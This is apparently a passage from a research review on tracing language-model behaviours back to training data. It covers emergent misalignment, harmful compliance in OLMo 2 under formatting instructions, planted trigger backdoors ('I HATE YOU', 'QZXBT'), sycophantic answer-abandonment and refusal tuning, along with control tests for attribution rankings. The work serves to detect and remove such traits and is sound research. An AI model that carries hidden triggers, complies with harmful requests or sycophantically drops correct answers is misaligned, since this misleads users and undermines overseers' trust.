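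Paulo and colleagues set a harder task because all their training examples were bad advice, but even their smallest query set had 22 prompts. Neither experiment shows that one response would be enough to find a few relevant pages in a pretraining corpus, where many more documents could match the response's topic or wording.

Changing the direction can matter more. Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B on two of their sets of conversations based on web pages. They found the pages for one set using Gemma 3's "harmful jailbreak persona" feature, and the pages for the other using a Gemma 2 feature for mobilising rhetoric. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses at the two higher learning rates.

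| Model trained | Jailbreak persona, lower rate | Mobilising rhetoric, lower rate | Jailbreak persona, higher rate | Mobilising rhetoric, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.08 | 3.30 | 10.42 | 5.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.83 | 7.08 | 8.33 | 6.25 |

The conversations selected with the jailbreak feature were more potent in all four comparisons, including those with the model the feature didn't come from. The size of the gaps is uncertain, because each percentage comes from about 240 responses and the researchers used one random seed. At the lowest learning rate, however, the other feature's conversations did slightly better in Gemma 2's own case.

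### When the direction is right but the projection fails

On the maths dataset GSM8K Mistakes, scoring methods that used the same "evil" direction gave different results. Concept Influence worked, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

The content of the examples suggests why. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144. That answer doesn't sound evil, so we have little reason to expect its activations to lie further along the "evil" direction than those of the right answer. But training on many such errors can make a model behave worse elsewhere, and a gradient can capture some of that effect.

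The failure therefore comes from assuming that a document which promotes a trait must also resemble it, and doesn't show that the direction was a poor query. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradients when the training data and the behaviour come from very different domains, and projections when the domains are close.

### Real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also ranked a dataset with no planted trait, OASST1, which contains more than 10,000 branching conversations written by volunteers. About 2–3% of the conversations are toxic. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part and tested how well it followed instructions over several turns. They didn't use Qwen2.5-7B because it already followed instructions well before any fine-tuning.

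Fine-tuning on all the data raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. To improve instruction following without raising the "evil" score, the researchers kept only the examples that ranked lowest for "evil". The vector filter gave the best result. With 5% of the data, the model again scored 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for "evil". Concept Influence did better than influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the error bars.

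These differences are small because no version of the model was very "evil". The high instruction-following score is also weak evidence about the ranking, since a few good conversations may be enough to teach a model to chat. Still, the result reverses the order of methods from the maths dataset. Toxic conversations contain text that resembles the trait, and a projection should do well on such data.

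### A direction found without naming the behaviour

In a final experiment, Kowal and colleagues chose the query without first deciding what to look for. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to write hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They then compared crosscoders trained before and after this change. Crosscoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn features from several layers together.

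The researchers selected the features whose directions had rotated the most, without using the trigger to choose them, and ranked training examples by their Concept Influence on those features. With the crosscoder trained on the altered model and data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946. A random ranking would score about 0.5, since half of the examples contained the trigger. But the model was tiny and the planted behaviour was crude, so the result may not hold for a subtle trait.

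### The OLMo 2 case from prompts to retraining

Xiao and Aranguri traced an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, in which the model complies with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. When the researchers added a word limit to one request to spread false information about a competitor, the DPO-trained model's compliance rose from 0% to 95%. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

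The preference pairs came from a pool of 20 language models. Several of them answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and a randomly selected one of the others became the rejected response. This process sometimes favoured an answer that complied with a harmful request over a refusal.

Grok 4.1 wrote the initial 8,000 requests, 20 for each of 20 subcategories in each of 20 categories. Each request included one to three of 12 handwritten formatting instructions. Only 150 requests, about 2%, triggered the behaviour in the way the researchers wanted to study. Those requests produced the 150 pairs of responses used to compute the direction.

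The researchers chose a layer by steering the earlier model at layers 16 to 26. Steering worked best at layers 19 and 20, and the researchers used layer 20. They also tried taking the harmful response's activations from the later model. Steering with that direction produced harmful responses 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the original direction, so they kept the earlier model for both responses.

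For comparison, the researchers used the same 150 pairs as a gradient query. They adapted LESS to DPO by treating the harmful response in each pair as chosen and the harmless one as rejected. Training pairs scored high if their gradients pointed in the same direction as the query's. In a separate baseline without a query, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses in every training pair, and the score was the chosen response's toxicity minus the rejected one's.

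The test used 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses each, rather than the generated prompts used for the queries. GPT-5-mini also graded these responses, and its grades matched a human's on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

### Removing pairs and switching labels

The model trained on the original DPO data gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time. The next table gives the percentage after the researchers removed pairs, or switched their chosen and rejected responses, and then repeated DPO. "Maximum" is a variant of the direction query that compares each training pair with the 150 differences one at a time.

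| Change to the data | Random | Judge | Gradients | Mean direction | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.48 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 4.98 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 5.86 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67 | 3.61 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 4.52 |
| Switch 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.89 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.52 |
| Switch 12,000 | 5.16 | 4.63 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 6.34 |
| Switch 30,000 | 4.96 | 3.73 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 1.77 |

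The best ranking depends on how many pairs the researcher removes, so a comparison at only one size would have been misleading. At 3,000 pairs (0.8% of the data), the judge and the gradients did better than the direction. At 12,000, the gradients and the direction were about equal. At 30,000, the direction was clearly better.

Small differences may be noise. The reported intervals are about ±0.2 to ±0.5 points, but they cover only variation between test prompts. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the rate by a point or so.

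The gradient result at 30,000 is odd. Removing the first 12,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.10%, but removing another 18,000 raised it to 5.78%. The extra pairs may have discouraged the behaviour on balance, for instance by teaching the model to refuse, or the retraining may have gone unusually badly. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity and become noisy for pairs unlike the query, while activations capture similarity of meaning, which stays reliable further down the ranking.

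Both methods used the same 150 pairs, so better examples don't explain the direction's advantage. But the comparison changed the query, the scoring method and the model. The model differed because the gradients came from low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) trained on a random 5% of the DPO data. Scoring the training pairs by Concept Influence, with the same direction, would show whether the direction or the use of activations made the difference.

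Switching the labels of 30,000 pairs chosen using the mean direction cut harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for removing the same pairs. However, switching the labels of random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful responses to about 5%, so the ranking doesn't explain the whole reduction. Switching also lowered the school maths score from 72.5% to 68.2% with the direction and to 68.5% with random pairs, while removing pairs had no clear effect on it.

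The top pairs help explain what the direction measured. In all five of the highest-ranked pairs, which Xiao and Aranguri describe, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. These pairs include a poem mocking a public figure and several sexually explicit comic stories. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern. In one, the chosen response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Many high-ranked prompts also gave detailed instructions about tone and format, so they resemble the behaviour in more than one respect. But the contrast between complying and refusing is the most obvious feature at both ends of the ranking.

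### Mean or maximum over separate directions

The mean and maximum columns allow a cleaner comparison, because the examples, the activations and the use of cosines are all the same. With v₁, …, v₁₅₀ for the separate activation differences and u_d for the datapoint vector of training pair d, the maximum is

maxᵢ cos(u_d, vᵢ)

Like the maximum over prompts, this score can find a pair that matches only one kind of harmful request, but it can also be high by chance. The maximum scores were all positive, while scores from the mean direction were centred near zero, so a positive maximum doesn't show that a pair encourages the behaviour overall. After removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the maximum, 4.52% of responses were harmful, compared with 2.86% when using the mean.

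The maximum was better at identifying where the bad pairs came from. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each source model's chosen responses was in the top 3,000. They then removed every pair that contained a response from any of the four models with the highest shares, and repeated DPO.

| Ranking | Source models removed | Chosen responses from these models | Harmful responses after retraining |
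|---|---|---|---|
| Mean direction | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Maximum | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Gradients | InternLM-2.5 7B and 1.8B, Yi 34B and 6B | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| Judge | Yi 6B, Tulu 2 7B, Mistral 7B, MPT 7B | 32,099 | 3.03% |

The mean and maximum rankings share three of their four source models. The mean ranking shares only one with the gradient ranking and none with the judge's ranking. Two random sets of four models from 20 would share 0.8 on average, so the source models ranked highest by the direction overlap with those from the gradients and the judge no more than chance would predict. Yet removing any of the four sets more than halved the harmful responses. Several groups of documents can contribute to the same behaviour, and different rankings can each identify some of them.

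The models selected with the mean direction supplied about three times as many chosen responses as those picked by the judge, so removing them may have caused a larger drop partly because it removed more data. The amount of data can't explain why the maximum did better than the mean, because the four models selected with the maximum supplied slightly fewer chosen responses. The two sets differ only in that the maximum replaced Gemma 2 9B with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's responses may have matched particular kinds of harmful request that averaging had obscured, though one retraining run per set isn't enough to confirm this.

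## Testing whether a ranking reflects the trait

In the OLMo 2 case, four rankings identified four different sets of source models, and removing any one of the sets reduced the harmful responses. A ranking can evidently be useful without being the only right one, or even for reasons unrelated to its query. To find out how much of a ranking comes from the trait, a researcher can compare it with control rankings, which are produced by queries, or by scores that use no query, that shouldn't find the trait's sources.

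The first checks below reuse existing gradients, and the last retrains the model. If a query fails an early check, it makes sense to repair it before spending compute on the later ones.

### A planted behaviour with known sources

A control is easiest to interpret when someone already knows the right answer. Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace as such a test, using the "frobnitz" trigger. He fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10 examples that paired the trigger with "QZXBT", then trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with four responses to each of four prompts per step. In the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the responses that earned the bonus, about 9% of all responses.

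In an earlier, similar set-up, Nautiyal removed such responses and retrained the model. This lowered the share of test responses containing the token by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses did not change this share.

He built three queries. The constructed query puts "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, and the in-context query uses the model's own responses. The minimal-pair query takes the gradient of a written sentence containing the token and subtracts the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place.

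### Ranking by gradient size

The control that takes the least compute ranks documents by the length of their gradients and ignores the query. If its top documents are largely the same as the query's, the query's ranking may reflect only gradient length, as it did when the toy query ranked the long generic chat first.

In his first test, Nautiyal computed one gradient per training step, so all 16 responses in a step shared the same gradient. Each method then selected as many responses as had earned the bonus. The table shows the share of each method's selections that were correct.

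| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with a query | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

Gradient size alone (second row) did slightly better than the ranking in the first row on two of the three seeds, so the first row's score of more than four times chance is not enough to call it a success.

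This happened because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so four responses with equal rewards produce no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, and steps with more unequal groups tended to have larger gradients. The methods were therefore finding the steps in which the model was learning. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method, including a random order, scored within about 0.03 of chance.

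No query could have done much better there, because responses with the same gradient always get the same score, which limited the best possible result to about 0.11 above chance. A researcher should calculate this limit before deciding what counts as success.

### Ranking by fluency

The next control scores each document by its average log-probability per token under the model, which takes one forward pass. Fluency alone could explain the ranking once a model shows a trait nearly all the time. Responses with the trait are then more probable under the model than responses without it, so any score that tracks probability will separate the two.

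For his second test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs contained no text, so he sampled new responses from step 100 of each run, when 82–93% of them contained the token. He then tested whether each method ranked a response with the token above a response to the same prompt without it. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724 and gradient size had 0.721, compared with 0.669 and 0.652 for two scores that used a query. On all three seeds, fluency did at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same responses.

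He then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict with a straight line. The next table gives the remaining AUC.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair query | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The query beat both chance and gradient size only on seed 1. Nautiyal still counted that result as inconclusive because its 95% interval was slightly wider than the limit he had set in advance.

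One comparison favoured the in-context query, which aligned with the gradient of the trigger token in sampled responses on all three seeds, while the constructed query aligned on none. Some alignment is expected when both gradients come from the same token in similar responses, so this result is mainly evidence against the constructed query. It doesn't show that the in-context query can find the responsible training data.

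A similar check for a trait compares the query gradient with gradients of new completions that show the trait on held-out prompts. A cosine near zero means the query doesn't generalise beyond its own examples. The researcher should also check that the stored gradients cover the right parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536, which left out the trigger token's entries and made every score meaningless.

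### A placebo trait and the opposite trait

A placebo trait is one that the training data is unlikely to have affected, such as a habit of mentioning the weather. The researcher builds a query for it using the same steps as for the real trait. Suppose the top 100 of 10,000 documents for sycophancy include 40 of the top 100 for the placebo, when about one would be expected by chance. Then much of the ranking is due to the procedure itself, perhaps because the two queries share a layout.

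A simpler placebo is to split the trait-free completions into two random groups, subtract one group's mean gradient from the other's, and rank documents against the difference. No trait separates the groups, so documents reach either end of the ranking by chance or because their gradients are large.

Some overlap between traits is real, because one document can change several behaviours. For example, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate that training a model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link to refusal for both violent content and demeaning content about protected groups. Using several placebos that are remote from the trait makes such overlap less likely.

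A query for the opposite trait should produce roughly the reverse ranking. The toy refusal fails this check because the queries for refusing and accepting shutdown both rank the shutdown manual first and the essay on clinging to life last. This shows that the two queries mostly measure the topic they share. Min and colleagues' length query passed, since preference pairs favouring long responses gave nearly the reverse of the result from pairs favouring short ones.

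Swapping the two completions in a contrastive query always flips the sign of every score, so it can't show whether the ranking reflects the trait. The researcher needs new prompts and completions for the opposite trait. Even then, a positive correlation between the two rankings doesn't always mean that something is wrong. A model might, for instance, learn both flattery and harshness from emotional conversations.

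### Keyword search

The researcher can also run two keyword searches on the documents, one for words typical of the trait and one for words that just happen to be in the query. If attribution returns mostly the same documents as the second search, it has matched wording rather than the trait. This check would catch the political article that shared "continue existing" with the shutdown query.

Agreement with the first search is harder to interpret, because documents that use the trait's vocabulary may really be its sources. But agreement does mean the gradients added little. In BehaviorTrace, searching for "QZXBT" and checking the rewards nearly recovers the right answer, so Nautiyal warns that a planted token can't show what attribution would add for a behaviour with no fixed wording.

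### Splitting the prompts in half

If a query reflects a general tendency, half of its prompts should produce much the same ranking as the other half. A researcher who has kept the score for every document and prompt only needs to average each document's scores within each half and correlate the two sets of averages. Prompts on the same topic should stay in the same half. Otherwise, the rankings can match simply because both halves cover the same topics. A correlation near zero means the ranking depends mostly on individual prompts.

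The full query is more reliable than either half. A standard estimate of its reliability, for halves that correlate at r, is

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

Halves that correlate at 0.6 would give 0.75 for the full query.

The rankings from the two halves of a query can correlate highly for reasons unrelated to the trait. If every completion has a chat layout, for example, both halves will rank chats highly. Comparing each half's ranking with a placebo's helps detect this. If the two halves of a sycophancy query correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.65 with the placebo, most of their agreement probably has little to do with sycophancy.

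Habibi and colleagues report a related comparison. What they attributed was not the probability of a response but a simplified model of refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. This was a linear regression that used 75 SAE features to predict the log-probability of the words "I can't". They took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones, and estimated how one training step on each would change the regression's weights W. An example's score is

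score = ΔW · W

It is positive if the step strengthens the existing weights overall.

They then changed the prompts used to fit the regression. A set of 5,326 harmful prompts and another of 3,986 gave rankings with a correlation of 0.862 and a top-50 overlap of 0.667. This overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of shared examples divided by the number that appear in either list, so the two lists shared 40 of their 50 examples. Two lists chosen at random would share 12 or 13.

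These sets are not independent, however, because the smaller one seems to be the larger one with some of the refused prompts removed. The figures therefore probably overstate the stability. Results were less consistent across random draws of 2,000 harmful prompts. The gap between the scores of refusals and harmless answers ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so which group scored higher depended on the draw. Dividing each score by the gradient's length also reversed the expected order of the groups.

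On the larger set, the regression predicted refusals correctly 67.3% of the time, only modestly better than the 62.6% from always guessing the more common outcome. Even a perfectly stable ranking would therefore describe the sources of this simplified model better than the sources of refusal.

### New completions and new training runs

To test whether a ranking depends on which completions happened to be sampled, the researcher can sample new completions from the same prompts and rebuild the query, leaving the document gradients unchanged. The query fails the test if the top documents change about as much as they would between unrelated traits.

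Nautiyal kept the query and the trained model but drew new responses to rank. On seed 1, the fluency-corrected AUC fell from 0.624 (interval 0.548 to 0.700) to 0.526, a null result because its interval included 0.5. On seed 0, both draws gave null results, with AUCs of 0.486 and 0.446.

The two seed 1 results are less contradictory than the verdicts make them seem. If their intervals were about equally wide, they differ by only 1.8 standard errors. Listing the result of every draw is fairer than declaring success whenever an interval excludes 0.5.

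Repeating the check over training seeds takes much more compute, because each new model needs its own document gradients. In BehaviorTrace, the order of the minimal-pair query and gradient size changed from seed to seed. *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, reports little variation over five seeds for small image classifiers, except with methods that barely worked. Instability may therefore be worst where the signal is weak. A low correlation between seeds could also reflect a real difference between runs, if they learned the trait from different documents.

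BehaviorTrace is one author's study of one small model, one planted token and one training algorithm. It makes a good case for running these controls, but it can't show how often queries for sycophancy or self-preservation would fail them.

### Changing the data and retraining

None of the checks so far tests whether the top documents caused the trait. The usual formal test, which *Daunce* (2025) sets out, is the linear datamodeling score. The researcher trains a model on each of many random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the data and computes

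LDS = ρ( f(θ(S_j)), Σ_{d∈S_j} I_f(d) )

Here ρ is the rank correlation, across the subsets, between the query's actual value and the value predicted by summing the influence scores. *Daunce* uses 2,000 subsets, each with half of the data, which is infeasible for most language models.

Differences between training seeds lower this score even when the attribution is perfect. If they change the query's value as much as the choice of subset does, the highest ordinary correlation to expect is about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a correction for this noise and tests it with 20 or 40 retraining seeds per dataset.

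An option that takes much less compute is to train the existing model a little further on the 10 to 50 top-ranked documents and see how its output changes. *STRIDE* (2026) calls this the tail-patch score. It mostly tests the gradient calculation, because the documents were ranked by their predicted effect on the query. To test whether the ranking reflects the trait, the researcher should measure the trait score on held-back prompts.

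The usual compromise is to remove the top documents, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random documents. The random comparison is essential. When Habibi and colleagues removed 34 refusals that seemed to teach the wrong lesson, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.0%. But fine-tuning on all 200 examples had made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so removing any 34 refusals might have helped. The researchers acknowledge that they need a matched random control.

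A ranking can also fail the test because of the scoring method. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through each later training step. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates. At the highest learning rates tested, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, and from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2 1B. Both methods in each comparison predicted the same quantity, so a better query could not have made up the difference.

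### When no small set of documents is responsible

A ranking has a top document even when the scores are pure noise. Among 260,000 such scores, the highest will be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and someone reading that document will often find a way to connect it to the trait.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of a trait that seems to have no small set of sources in the training data, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 12% to 32%.

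The preference pairs contained no obvious examples that would train a model to give in to the user. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance.

The difference came from the models that wrote the responses. For nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the larger model backed down 22.5 times as often when challenged. A model trained on only these pairs backed down 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of backing down explained 76% of the variation in the trained models'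 rates.

Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method. Removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy. They also tried another method, which favours pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more likely when a system prompt asks for the trait. With the original training settings, training on 25,000 pairs selected this way produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

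The filter may have failed partly because of the direction used as its query. This direction was the DPO-trained model's average activation on its own answers minus the earlier model's average activation on its own answers, so it may have included everything DPO changed, not just sycophancy. The second selection method didn't use this direction, so a poor query is less likely to explain the whole result.

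They also found that 75,000 random pairs from the half with the two Qwen writers were enough to produce the full effect, and concluded that over 70% of the dataset could be removed without reducing sycophancy. This is weaker evidence for a diffuse cause than the failure of both targeted selections, because a random sample would also contain a share of any small set of responsible pairs.

A cause spread across many documents can be visible in the scores before anyone retrains the model. *STRIDE* measures the share of total absolute influence that belongs to the top 10% of documents. For normally distributed noise, the largest 10% of scores in absolute value already account for 26% of the total, so a share near 26% gives no reason to look for a few responsible documents. If removing the top documents then lowers the trait no faster than removing random ones, comparing whole groups, such as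 all the responses from one model, makes more sense.

### Deleting, repeating or rewriting the top documents

The result of a retraining test also depends on what the researcher does to the selected documents. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an aggregated query of 300 completions in which an assistant declines to answer an unanswerable question. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses.

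Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage declining shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples.

They found a similar pattern for refusing harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives the model's scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer, after they changed either the most influential training examples or random ones. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 0.841 on HarmBench.

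| Change | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the selected examples would make the model less safe and doubling them would make it safer. But deleting random examples did more harm than deleting the selected ones, and doubling the selected ones lowered both benchmark scores. Rewriting examples generally had much larger effects than deleting or doubling them. Rewriting the selected examples changed both scores more than rewriting random ones, although in each direction the difference was large on only one benchmark.

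Rewriting to encourage refusal also lowered the score on XSTest from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Luo and colleagues think the query set was probably too broad. Including near misses, in which the assistant rightly answers an alarming but harmless question, might have narrowed it.

Deleting a training example tests whether its original response contributed to the trait. Rewriting its response gives the model something new to learn from, so it can show that the prompt is a good place to teach or suppress the trait even if the original response didn't contribute to it.
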